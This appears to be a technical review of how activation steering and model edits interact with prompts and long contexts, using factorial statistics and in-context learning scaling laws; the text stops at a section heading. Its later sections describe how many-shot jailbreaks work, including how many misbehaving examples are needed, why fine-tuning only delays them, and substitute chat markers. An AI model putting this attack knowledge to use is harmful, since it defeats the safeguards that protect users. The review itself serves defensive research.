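# Activation steering and model edits combined with prompts and long contexts

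## Internal edits, prompts and long contexts: the background

Activation steering and model editing change the behaviour of a trained language model by altering its internals. Steering alters the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. Model editing changes some of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The term *internal edit* covers both. A prompt changes behaviour through the model's input. Every model in use runs on some prompt, so an internal edit always acts together with one, and the two can have opposing effects.

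Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, set up such a conflict in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. They asked the model whether it would say a given statement, yes or no, and one of the two answers always fitted a psychopathic personality. In some runs they steered the model away from the psychopathic answer while filling the prompt with up to 128 earlier exchanges in which the assistant had always answered that way. With this steering, the model needed more examples before it took up the persona. But with the longest prompts it gave the psychopathic answer nearly every time, at every strength within the range where steering worked normally. Far beyond that range, the answers drifted to an even split between yes and no, even after very long prompts, because the model's behaviour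 had broken down.

An internal edit may have no effect once the prompt works against it. If both have an effect, the two effects may add together, or one may change the other. Which of these happens matters most where a developer relies on an edit as a safeguard, because the developer controls the edit but users write much of the prompt.

### How a prompt reaches the answer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each next token from the ones before it. Nearly all current models are transformers. In a transformer every token position starts out as a vector, a long list of numbers, and that vector passes through a stack of layers (80 of them in Llama 3.3 70B, for example). Each layer adds something to the vector and passes the result on. The running total is the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from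 the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the update at layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the residual stream after the layer, and Attn and MLP are the outputs of the layer's two components. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately and does much of the recall of facts. Attention moves information between positions.

For attention, the model computes a query, a key and a value vector at every position. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values using those weights. It then adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. The text of a prompt can influence what the model computes at later positions only through attention.

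Keys and values do not change once the model has computed them, so the model keeps them in memory, in the *key-value cache*, instead of recomputing them for each new token. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) point out in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* that a developer can compute the cache for a fixed opening text once and reuse it across many requests. While the model is answering, a long prompt is present in it as a long list of cached keys and values.

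### Steering: adding, removing and capping

Steering usually adds a fixed vector to the residual stream. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) computed such a vector from a single pair of prompts. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate" and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. Adding the difference while the model continued another text made the continuation warmer.

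One pair of prompts gives a noisy direction. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged over hundreds of pairs. Each pair consisted of the same multiple-choice question with two different answer letters at the end, one showing the behaviour and the other its opposite, and they recorded the residual stream at the answer letter. This recipe, known as *difference of means* or *contrastive activation addition*, is still the standard one:

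d = (mean of h over examples with the behaviour) − (mean of h over examples without it)

At run time the steered model replaces h, at a chosen layer, with

h + m·d

The vector d is the *steering vector* and the number m is the *steering strength*. A positive m makes the behaviour more likely and a negative m makes it less likely. Papers also write α, c or λ for m.

Researchers choose m by trial and error. Panickssery and colleagues used only small values because larger ones made the text worse. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that, in a simplified transformer, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls as m grows, with tokens of the target concept peaking later than the others. The paper also tests its predictions on eleven language models. The position of the peak depends on the context, so a strength that suits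 a short question may be wrong for the same question at the end of a long prompt.

The formula also doesn't specify the token positions at which to add the vector, and practice varies. Panickssery and colleagues added it at every position after the user's prompt. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, added it only at the last position. The choice matters when steering is combined with long prompts because it affects the cache. Adding the vector only after the prompt leaves the prompt's cached keys and values unchanged, including those for any examples in it, whereas adding it at every position changes them at all layers above the steered one. In either case, the change spreads. Belitsky and colleagues describe it as moving up through the remaining layers and forward into later tokens, and warn that repeated additions can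 compound until the text degrades. They instead edit the cache once, after the model has processed the prompt.

Adding is not the only operation. An experimenter can instead remove a direction, by measuring how much of it the residual stream contains and subtracting that amount. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) lists this as "vector rejection":

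h − ((h·d)/(d·d)) d

A third operation, *activation capping*, acts only when needed. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, developed it after observing that models drift away from their usual assistant persona in some long conversations, especially therapy-like ones and philosophical discussions about AI. They found a direction v that separates the default persona from other characters and kept the activation's component along it from falling below a floor τ:

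h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the component of h along v, with v scaled to length one. The formula raises this component to τ if it is below τ and otherwise leaves h unchanged. Replacing min with max makes τ an upper limit. They set τ at the 25th percentile of the values measured across a large set of responses, which is roughly the ordinary assistant's value.

The three operations affect a prompt's influence differently. Suppose the prompt has produced a component c along some direction of length one. After adding, the component is c + m. After removing, it is 0, and after capping from below, it is c or τ, whichever is larger. Adding therefore keeps the prompt's contribution and shifts it by a constant, which a strong enough prompt can outweigh. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticises contrastive activation addition for not accounting for how much of the behaviour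 the context already produces, which means that the strength alone does not determine the outcome.

Removing or capping a direction overrides the prompt, but only along that direction and only at the layers where the edit operates. Later layers can write the same direction back into the residual stream, which may be why Lu and colleagues found capping useful only when they applied it at several layers at once (8 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B). A behaviour can also have more than one internal representation. Barez and colleagues note that finding a direction that controls refusal does not show that this direction fully represents refusal.

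### Weight edits

A *weight edit* is a lasting, targeted change to a model's parameters, usually made to replace one stored fact with another. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. For example, GPT-style models complete a sentence about the city where the Space Needle stands with "Seattle". Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes one weight matrix in one middle layer to link the subject's internal representation to a new object, so that the model answers "Paris" instead. A successful edit should also change the answer to rephrased questions and leave unrelated facts unchanged.

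Unlike a steering vector, such an edit needs no intervention while the model runs. It is present for every token of every prompt, but it has an effect mainly where the subject is mentioned. On a test set of 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the inserted answer 99.8% of the time after a ROME edit when prompted with the edited statement itself. Such results are little evidence of how edits perform in longer prompts. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) reports that even editing methods that otherwise perform well often fail when other text comes before the question.

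### What the prompt can contain

A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the developer normally places before the conversation. These instructions can explicitly call for a behaviour or forbid it. *In-context examples*, or *shots*, are questions with answers included in the prompt. The model picks up a pattern from them without instructions or any change to its weights.

The number of examples in a prompt strongly affects the model's behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues tried a few examples in early experiments, found them weaker than system prompts for the behaviours they studied, and compared steering only with system prompts. Many-shot prompts contain dozens or hundreds of examples. In tests by Bigelow and colleagues, behaviour changed slowly at first as examples were added, then quickly, and then levelled off. They model this pattern with a power law. A *many-shot jailbreak*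 exploits the effect by including many examples of an assistant misbehaving, which leads the model to misbehave too.

In a long conversation, the model's own replies become part of the context for its later replies. Steering that changes an early reply therefore also changes the context for later replies, even if the experimenter has since switched the steering off.

### When an edit persists and when it breaks

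An internal edit *persists* in a context if the edited model still differs from the unedited model in the intended direction when both are given that context. It *breaks* if the difference disappears or reverses, or if the edited model's output becomes incoherent.

The persona experiment showed two of these failures. Under the longest prompts, the steered and unsteered models gave practically the same answers, at least in terms of probability. (Probabilities of 99% and 99.9% look alike but differ about tenfold in odds, which is one reason researchers often use log-odds.) At extreme steering strengths, the answers fell to chance. Reversal is harder to notice because averages hide it. Tan and colleagues measured how a model's preference for the trait's answer changed across seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, keeping the prompt the same, and took the slope of the line. In several of their 40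 datasets, the slope was negative for almost half of the questions, meaning that adding the vector made the behaviour less likely. An edit can therefore persist on average over a set of prompts but fail on many of them, so researchers who claim that an edit persists need to specify whether they mean on average or on each prompt.

Checking only whether the target behaviour is still visible is a weaker test of whether an edit persists, and it can mislead in both directions. Panickssery and colleagues combined steering with system prompts in Llama 2 13B Chat and recorded the average probability of the answer that showed each behaviour. When a system prompt asked for corrigibility, here a willingness to accept changes to oneself, the unsteered model gave the corrigible answer a probability of 0.79, and steering with m = −1 lowered this to 0.54. The drop of 25 percentage points under the same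 prompt shows that the edit still had an effect, even though the behaviour remained visible at nearly the level measured with neither prompt nor steering (0.57).

The result was the opposite for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. With a system prompt that favoured sycophancy, the probability was 0.67 without steering and 0.63 with steering towards sycophancy. Someone who saw only the second number might credit the steering for it.

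Weight edits require the same care. Suppose someone edits a model to place the Space Needle in Paris, then gives it a travel article that says the same thing. If the model answers "Paris", that doesn't show that the edit affected the answer, because an unedited model might copy it from the article. Checking this requires giving the unedited model the same prompt and comparing the answers.

To test whether an edit persists in a context, an experimenter takes two measurements in that context, one with the edit and one without it. To tell whether the context has strengthened or weakened the edit, the experimenter also has to measure the edit's effect without the context and choose a scale for comparing the two effects.

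## What it means for two effects to add up

To find out whether steering and a prompt combine as a sum, an experimenter needs at least four measurements: the rate of the behaviour with neither treatment, with steering only, with the prompt only, and with both. ("Neither" means an unsteered model on a neutral prompt.) This is a two-by-two *factorial design*, an experiment that includes every combination of two factors at two levels each. Here is an invented example:

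| | No steering | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 5% | 20% |
| Test prompt | 30% | 60% |

*Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) traces the theory of factorial designs to the statisticians R. A. Fisher and Frank Yates, who worked on agricultural experiments. Fisher argued that experimenters usually don't know whether one factor acts independently of the others, and that they cannot find out by varying one factor at a time.

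A *simple effect* is the effect of one treatment while the other stays fixed. Steering has two simple effects in the table, +15 percentage points on the neutral prompt and +30 on the test prompt. The *main effect* is their average, +22.5. The prompt's simple effects are +25 without steering and +40 with it, so its main effect is +32.5. The *interaction contrast* measures how far the combined effect departs from the sum of the separate ones:

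both − steering only − prompt only + neither = 60 − 20 − 30 + 5 = +15

This is also the difference between the two simple effects of steering (30 − 15) and between those of the prompt (40 − 25). A contrast of zero means that the effects add up. Yates halved the contrast, to 7.5 here, so that the simple effects of steering equal its main effect plus or minus that half (22.5 + 7.5 = 30 and 22.5 − 7.5 = 15). Comparing interactions across papers requires checking whether each paper reports the full or the halved contrast.

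A main effect can mislead when there is an interaction. In the table, steering raises the rate by 22.5 points on average, but not by that amount on either prompt, and a different choice of test prompts would give a different average. *Interpretation of interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) describes a study in which men who drank a lot of coffee had about a third of the risk of Parkinson's disease of men who drank none, while the data showed no such difference among women. An average over both sexes would not accurately describe the result for either men or women.

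Some clinical trials use the same four groups but assume that the interaction is zero. Walwyn and colleagues describe a trial that tested both aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase in 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks. Because the investigators assumed that the effects were additive, they could use every patient to estimate the effect of each drug. An experiment to test whether the effects of steering and prompts add up can't assume additivity, because that is what it is meant to test.

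### Why the answer depends on the scale

On the probability scale, steering adds 15 points to the 5% baseline and the prompt adds 25, so if the effects were additive, the rate with both would be 5 + 15 + 25 = 45%. The observed rate is 60%, so the interaction is positive.

On the log-odds scale, log(p/(1−p)), the four rates become:

| Condition | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | −2.944 |
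| Steering only | 20% | −1.386 |
| Prompt only | 30% | −0.847 |
| Both | 60% | 0.405 |

Steering alone adds 1.558 and the prompt alone adds 2.097. The sum is −2.944 + 1.558 + 2.097 = 0.711, which corresponds to a probability of about 67%. The observed 60% is lower, so the interaction is negative, about −0.31.

Both calculations are correct. Steering adds twice as many percentage points with the test prompt as without it, but it multiplies the odds by less (3.5 instead of 4.75). The results differ because the curve that converts log-odds to probability is steep near 50% and flat near 0% and 100%. An increase of 1.558 in log-odds raises a rate of 5% by 15 points and a rate of 30% by 37 points. The observed gain with the prompt is 30 points, which falls between the two.

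Other scales give different answers. The probit scale, for example, converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Adding the two effects on that scale predicts 61%, which leaves almost no interaction.

This causes errors in practice because researchers often test for an interaction by fitting a logistic regression:

log-odds = γ₀ + γ₁S + γ₂P + γ₃SP

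Here S is 1 when steering is present and P is 1 when the prompt is present; each is 0 otherwise. The coefficient γ₃ is the interaction contrast in log-odds, −0.31 in the example. Ai and Norton (2003) pointed out in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models* that the interaction in probabilities is a different quantity and can have the opposite sign. They found 72 articles in 13 economics journals that used interaction terms in nonlinear models, and none interpreted the coefficient correctly.

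The sign of the interaction can also flip between scales in real data. In *A Tutorial on Interaction*, VanderWeele and Knol (2014) use lung cancer risks per thousand people of 1.1 for non-smokers without asbestos exposure, 6.7 with asbestos alone, 9.5 with smoking alone and 45.0 with both. Adding the two separate increases to the baseline predicts 15.1, far below the observed risk of 45.0. Multiplying the baseline by both risk ratios predicts about 58, above the observed risk.

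VanderWeele and Knol also note that if two factors both have an effect, they must interact on at least one of these two scales. Saying that steering and a prompt "interact" therefore means little without naming the scale. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, a study of gene-environment interactions, observes that with enough data, any nonlinear change of scale will turn an additive pattern into a detectable interaction.

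### Ceilings and floors

A rate cannot exceed 100%, so steering has little room to raise a behaviour that the prompt already produces almost every time. This limit is called a *ceiling effect*. Suppose a long prompt alone brings the rate to 97%, and steering multiplies the odds by 4.75, as it does on the neutral prompt. The rate then rises to 99.4%. An experimenter who sees a gain of 15 points on the neutral prompt and 2.4 points on the long one may conclude that the long prompt has made steering redundant, although steering changes the log-odds by the same amount in both cases. There is a similar *floor effect* when a behaviour is already rare. If it occurs in 2% of answers, steering against it can lower the rate by at most two points.

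Converting the rates to log-odds helps only if the measurement can still distinguish them. An experimenter who reads the probability of each answer directly from the model can easily tell 97% from 99.4%. Counting sampled answers is much less precise near the ceiling. One more answer out of 100 shifts the log-odds by 0.04 when the count goes from 50 to 51 but by 0.70 when it goes from 98 to 99, and a count of 100 has no finite log-odds. If both conditions score 100 out of 100, the experimenter cannot tell whether steering has lost its effect or kept it in full.

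Graded scores have a similar limit. Rohrer and Arslan (2021, *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*) simulated data with no interaction and then capped the outcome, as happens when a grader gives the top mark to every answer above some level. An ordinary regression on the capped scores showed an interaction. The interaction disappeared when they used a regression in which each top score meant "at least this high".

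Whether a ceiling effect matters depends on the purpose. For someone studying what steering does inside the model, the small gain at 97% is not evidence that the effect has weakened. But someone counting the answers that show the behaviour will find that steering adds very few at that level.

Whether two effects add up can depend on the scale of measurement even when scores stay away from 0% and 100%. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, regard ceilings and floors as only the most visible form of this scale dependence. Their example is a 100-kilometre drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves about 14, even though both increases are 10 km/h and neither speed nor travel time is near a limit.

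### Which interactions survive a change of scale

Berrington de González and Cox call an interaction *removable* if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. The transformation must be monotone, meaning that it may stretch or compress the scale but keeps the values in the same order. The interaction in the 5/20/30/60 example is removable, and the probit scale nearly removes it.

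Changing the scale cannot remove an interaction that reverses the direction of an effect. Suppose steering raises the rate from 5% to 20% on a neutral prompt but lowers it from 60% to 40% on the test prompt. On any increasing scale, 20% stays above 5% and 40% stays below 60%, so the effect of steering is always positive on the neutral prompt and negative on the test prompt. The difference between the two effects therefore cannot be zero.

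Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, introduced this distinction to psychologists studying memory, who measured the probability of a correct answer to draw conclusions about the information stored in memory. They usually knew only that the two increased together. Loftus showed that this was enough to interpret a reversal. But if the effects differ only in size, the same data may fit an interaction in memory, no interaction, or an interaction in the opposite direction. Steering experiments have the same problem when a researcher uses answer rates to infer how strongly a tendency is active inside a model.

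Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, turn this into a rule that of the three effects in any two-by-two table (two main effects and an interaction), the smallest is always uninterpretable without further assumptions. The rule requires Yates's halved version of the interaction. In the original example, the main effects are 32.5 and 22.5, and the interaction is 7.5. Because the interaction is the smallest, a change of scale can remove it. If it were larger than the main effect of steering, the two simple effects of steering would have opposite signs, and a change of scale could not remove it.

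The same logic applies to rankings. Suppose one steering vector cuts a behaviour to 10% on short prompts but leaves it at 50% on long ones, while a second cuts it to 15% on short prompts and leaves it at 30% on long ones. The first vector is better on short prompts and worse on long ones, and no monotone change of scale can remove that reversal. The negative slopes that Tan and colleagues found for some questions are also reversals, but between questions rather than prompt lengths.

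Reversals matter for decisions because giving everyone the treatment that is better on average then harms some of them. VanderWeele and Knol cite a breast cancer trial that compared two therapies, one with the drug tamoxifen and one without. The therapy without tamoxifen did better among patients under 50 with low progesterone receptor levels, and the therapy with it did better in all other groups. But Berrington de González and Cox warn against counting only reversals as interactions, because researchers would then overlook important differences in effect size. For example, a safeguard that prevents 30 bad answers in a hundred on short prompts but 3 in a hundred on long ones has a problem, even if the two effects are equal on some scale.

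### Three standards for "no interaction"

If the interaction differs only in size, a researcher has to decide what rate to expect from two treatments that do not interact. Three standards are common, and they give different predictions for the example:

| Standard | Predicted rate with both | Observed rate of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Additive risk | 45% | 15 points higher |
| Additive log-odds | 67% | 7 points lower |
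| Independent action | 41% | 19 points higher |

*Additive risk* is the right standard when the number of affected cases matters. VanderWeele and Knol imagine 100 doses of a drug and two groups of patients. The drug raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in the first group and from 4% to 9% in the second. The ratio is larger in the first group (2.5 against 2.25), but giving all 100 doses to the first group would cure three extra people, while giving them to the second would cure five. A developer who wants to know how many harmful answers steering prevents on a given kind of prompt has the same reason to compare differences in probability.

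*Additive log-odds* suits questions about an underlying tendency, especially when the rates without treatment differ widely. It never predicts a rate below 0% or above 100%, whereas multiplying the risk ratios in the example would predict 120%. There is also a mechanical argument for using it with language models, which give every possible next token a score. The log-odds between two tokens is the difference between their scores, so a steering vector that shifted this difference by a fixed amount in every context would have an additive effect in log-odds. But steering usually acts in a middle layer, and the later layers are nonlinear, so the shift is not guaranteed to be fixed.

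The choice between these two standards can reverse a practical recommendation. Rohrer and Arslan imagine a company that tests whether mentoring reduces quitting during a pandemic. Mentoring lowers the quitting rate from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote staff and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site staff. To keep the most people now, the company should mentor on-site staff. But if it expects their high quitting rate to end with the pandemic, it may do better to rely on the log-odds effect, which is larger among remote staff. Similarly, a developer who tests steering on prompts that produce unusually many bad answers must decide whether to predict results for those prompts or for ordinary ones.

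*Independent action* comes from pharmacology, where it often goes by the name of *Bliss independence*. Bliss (1939), in *The toxicity of poisons applied jointly*, separated several ways in which two poisons can combine. In one of them, each poison acts by its own route, and an organism that escapes one may still succumb to the other. In its simplest form the standard says:

1 − both = (1 − steering only) × (1 − prompt only) / (1 − neither)

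In the example, 95% of answers lack the behaviour with neither treatment. Steering alone leaves 80% without it, or 84% of those 95. The prompt alone leaves 70%, or 74% of them. If the two act independently, 0.84 × 0.74 = 62% of the 95 escape both, which is 59% of all answers, so the behaviour appears in the other 41%. (Many accounts omit the division because they assume that nothing happens without treatment. That version would predict 44% here.)

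The formula also assumes that susceptibility to one treatment is unrelated to susceptibility to the other, though Bliss recognised that the two may be associated. Suppose each question always gets the same answer in a given condition, and neither treatment ever suppresses the behaviour. If all the questions that respond to steering alone also respond to the prompt alone, the two treatments acting separately would produce the behaviour on 30% of questions. If the two groups of questions don't overlap, they would produce it on 45%. The observed rate is 60%, so at least 15% of the questions must produce the behaviour only when steering and the prompt are both present. VanderWeele and Knol describe how the additive scale can sometimes reveal cases that need both causes in this way. The inference does not apply directly to sampled answers, because the same question may get different answers in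 the same condition.

Independent action is a natural standard for two safeguards that work separately. If steering lets through 40% of harmful requests and a system prompt lets through 50%, the two together should let through 20%. This calculation multiplies the rates of harmful answers, whereas the earlier example multiplied the rates of answers without the behaviour. The prediction therefore depends on whether the researcher thinks of the treatments as causing the behaviour or blocking it. Log-odds avoid this ambiguity because swapping p and 1 − p only changes their sign.

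A good fit to any of these standards does not establish how the treatments work. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* makes this point about additive and multiplicative models of disease. Researchers who are unsure which scale to use can report results on more than one. VanderWeele and Knol recommend giving both additive and multiplicative measures, and *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* recommends log-odds as the default for outcomes between 0 and 1, with a second scale as a check. Publishing all four rates lets readers calculate any of these measures.

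### From two levels to a range of doses

Steering strength and the number of in-context examples are both doses, and a two-by-two table samples only two values of each. Its verdict may not hold at other values, even if the underlying rule never changes. Suppose steering multiplies the odds by 4.75 on every prompt:

| Rate with the prompt alone | Rate with steering added | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
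| 5% | 20% | 15 |
| 30% | 67% | 37 |
| 50% | 83% | 33 |
| 90% | 98% | 8 |
| 99% | 99.8% | 0.8 |

This table shows no interaction in log-odds. In probabilities, an experimenter who compared the neutral prompt (5%) with a medium-length one (30%) would report that the prompt strengthens steering, while one who compared it with a long prompt (99%) would report that the prompt makes steering nearly useless. VanderWeele and Knol likewise warn that when exposures vary in amount, the sign of the additive interaction may depend on which two amounts the researcher compares.

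Additivity over a range of doses also does not require straight lines. For two factors that vary in amount, Berrington de González and Cox write the absence of interaction as a sum of two functions, one for each factor. With m for the steering strength and N for the number of examples, that is

outcome = f(m) + g(N)

Both functions may curve. The effect of examples can level off as N grows, and the effect of steering can peak and then decline as m grows. Additivity requires only that changing m from one value to another shifts the outcome by the same amount at every N. Finding this for moderate strengths and short prompts doesn't show that it holds for much longer prompts or at strengths where the model's output breaks down. Researchers who combine steering with a prompt therefore have to determine on which scale the effects are additive and over what range of doses.

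## How behaviour changes as examples accumulate in a prompt

The function g(N) describes what N in-context examples contribute to a behaviour without steering. Much of what researchers know about g(N) over long prompts comes from many-shot jailbreaks, which use hundreds of examples and work against a tendency that safety training has made strong.

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) tested how models answer a new question after a prompt filled with up to 256 exchanges in which an assistant behaves badly. The models were Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, all since replaced by newer ones. In the exchanges, the assistant complied with harmful requests, gave yes-or-no answers that fit a malevolent personality, or replied to ordinary questions with insults. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 consistently led it to copy the behaviour.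 About 128 examples were enough to make all five models give the malevolent answers to the personality questions. The rate of harmful replies to harmful requests was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

### The power law

Because counts reveal little when a behaviour is very rare, Anil and colleagues also measured the *negative log-likelihood* (NLL), which is −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful reply. The NLL is 0 when the reply is certain and grows as the reply becomes less likely. Averaged over many questions, it followed a power law:

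NLL = C·N^(−α) + K

K is a floor that the NLL approaches as N grows. If K is zero, taking logarithms gives a straight line:

log NLL = log C − α log N

The *intercept*, log C, is the height of the line at one example, and a higher intercept means the harmful reply is less likely at that point. The *exponent*, α, is the steepness of the line, which shows how quickly the model picks up the behaviour from further examples. The table below uses invented values to show how each affects the probability of the harmful reply.

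| Examples | C = 8, α = 0.5 | Higher intercept (C = 16, α = 0.5) | Lower exponent (C = 8, α = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 16 | 14% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% | 6% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 1,024 | 78% | 61% | 24% |

The *crossover point*, N*, is the number of examples at which the behaviour becomes more likely than not. It is about 133 in the first column, 533 in the second and 17,700 in the third.

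For yes-or-no questions, these probabilities are rates of behaviour. For longer replies, the NLL measures how likely the model is to produce one exact wording, which is very unlikely even if the model misbehaves every time. The NLL therefore shows how fast the model is moving towards the behaviour, but not how often the behaviour occurs.

Anil and colleagues found power laws on harmless tasks too, such as trivia and logic questions, and took this as evidence that many-shot jailbreaks exploit ordinary in-context learning. If so, it may be hard to remove the weakness without also damaging that useful ability. They also found that larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger exponents on many tasks, and so needed fewer examples to reach a given probability.

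### Why a higher intercept only delays the behaviour

Developers usually make a model safer by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on selected data. Anil and colleagues tracked the power law during two standard kinds of fine-tuning: supervised learning, in which the model imitates good replies, and reinforcement learning, in which it is rewarded for producing them. Both raised the power law's intercept but did not lower its exponent.

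They then trained on the attack, using prompts with up to ten bad examples followed by a harmless reply, and tested the result with up to 30 examples. The intercept rose again and the exponent still hardly changed. Reinforcement learning on similar prompts, in a smaller Claude 2.0 model, gave the same pattern.

The second column of the table shows why this amounts to a delay. Doubling C makes the harmful reply thousands of times less likely after one example, but every probability in the first column reappears in the second at four times as many examples. In general, doubling C multiplies the number of examples needed by 2^(1/α), which is 4 when α is 0.5 but only 2 when α is 1. The same rise in the intercept therefore delays the harmful reply less in a model that learns faster from its context. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for general readers, concludes that fine-tuning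 "merely delayed the jailbreak".

A delay can be enough if the crossover point lies beyond the longest prompt the model accepts. But that limit grew from about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 to a million in some models a little over a year later. Attackers can also combine many-shot prompts with other jailbreaks, which reduced the number of examples needed in some tests by Anil and colleagues. Lasting protection would require an exponent near zero or a floor K high enough to keep the behaviour rare at any prompt length, and their fine-tuning achieved neither.

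### Training that flattened the curve

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) got a different result from the earlier paper, which Panickssery also co-wrote. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 items. Some were many-shot attacks containing 8 to 65 examples of insults or 8 to 49 examples of answers to harmful questions, and each attack ended with a proper reply. The rest were normal conversations and a few number-sequence puzzles, which they included to preserve in-context learning.

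Half of the attacks used examples with the special markers that tell a chat model who is speaking, and the other half used made-up markers. A company that hosts a model can strip the real markers from user input, which forces an attacker to use substitutes.

On insults, the slope of the line went from −0.013 before training to 0.001 after it, so further examples no longer made an insult more likely. On two sets of harmful questions from sources that they had not used in training, the slopes were also slightly above zero (0.010 and 0.002). Two AI judges assessed the replies to the longest attacks:

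| Attack | Appropriate replies before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Insults | 3–4% | 97–100% |
| Harmful questions, same source as the training data | 54–56% | 98% |
| Harmful questions, second source | 71% | 99% |
| Harmful questions, third source | 78–79% | 96% |

The side effects were small. The tuned model did as well as the original on a task it could learn only from examples in the prompt (labelling digits as odd or even), and its scores on a standard conversation test were not significantly different. It also refused fewer harmless requests. It did clearly worse only in long, friendly conversations, where the judges, seeing replies from both models side by side, preferred the original in 52–59% of cases and the tuned model in 18–23%. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect the cause is style, since the tuned model explained less and used fewer lists.

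Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the flatter slope to the made-up markers, without which the tuned model did not generalise beyond its training data. The difference in attack length between training and testing may matter as much. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 examples and tested on up to 30, so they measured whether the training carried over to longer attacks. Ackerman and Panickssery tested on at most 48 examples, a length their training attacks already covered. The models also differed in size and origin, and neither paper varied these factors one at a time.

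The flattening was also incomplete. On harmful questions from the same source as the training data, a slope of −0.011 remained. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the tuned model would begin to fail there at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, which is four times what they give as the model's context window (8,192 tokens). But Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, ran Llama 3.1 models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. If the estimate is right, the training only increased the number of examples this attack needs, and an attacker could still supply enough of them.

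### Examples as evidence

The power law describes the curve without explaining it. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, start from an explanation and derive a curve. In their account, the model behaves as though it were uncertain which task it is facing, and each example is evidence. In the simplest case there are two hypotheses: that the conversation calls for the demonstrated behaviour, with prior probability ρ₊, and that it does not, with prior probability ρ₋. The demonstrated answer has probability P₊ under the first hypothesis and P₋ under the second. By Bayes' theorem, the odds between the hypotheses after N examples are

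(ρ₊/ρ₋) × (P₊/P₋)^(kN)

where k measures how much the model takes from each example. The probability that the model gives the demonstrated answer next is the average of P₊ and P₋, weighted by how probable the two hypotheses now are.

Suppose P₊ is 95%, P₋ is 5%, k is 0.05 and the prior ρ₊ is one in a thousand. With no examples, the model gives the demonstrated answer about 5% of the time. The first few examples hardly change this because the second hypothesis is still far more probable. The rate reaches 50% at about 47 examples and eventually levels off at 95%.

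Arora and colleagues criticise the pure power law because it levels off only when N is large. As N approaches zero, N^(−α) grows without limit, so the formula gives an infinite NLL for a prompt without examples, whereas a real model's NLL is finite. They also argue that curves that level off at both ends fit real models better, and that the simplified mechanism Anil and colleagues used to explain the power law therefore cannot be the real one.

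Curve fitting did not clearly favour the Bayesian law in seven Gemma and Llama models. The average error was 0.168 for the power law, 0.163 for the Bayesian law and 0.160 for a logistic curve in log N, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The Bayesian law did better at prediction in small models that Arora and colleagues trained on artificial data. When they fitted each law to the first 5% of a curve and predicted the rest, the error was 0.049 for the Bayesian law and 0.062 for the power law. They do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian.

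Under both accounts, fine-tuning delays the change in behaviour, but by different amounts. In the Bayesian example, cutting the prior tenfold moves the crossover point from 47 examples to about 63, and another tenfold cut moves it to about 78. Each cut adds the same number of examples, whereas raising the intercept of a power law multiplies the number. If the Bayesian account is right, safety training that only lowers the prior offers much less protection against long prompts than the power law implies. Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after its instruction training and found that the training had lowered the prior probability of unsafe behaviours. With enough examples, though, the model's probability that the prompt called for those behaviours still rose to nearly 1.

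The two laws also differ in how the log-odds between the hypotheses change. In the Bayesian law, the log-odds rise linearly with the number of examples, N, because every example counts equally. Bigelow and colleagues make later examples count for less by replacing N with N^(1−α), and they found that steering shifts the resulting S-shaped curve.

### The content of the examples and the length of the prompt

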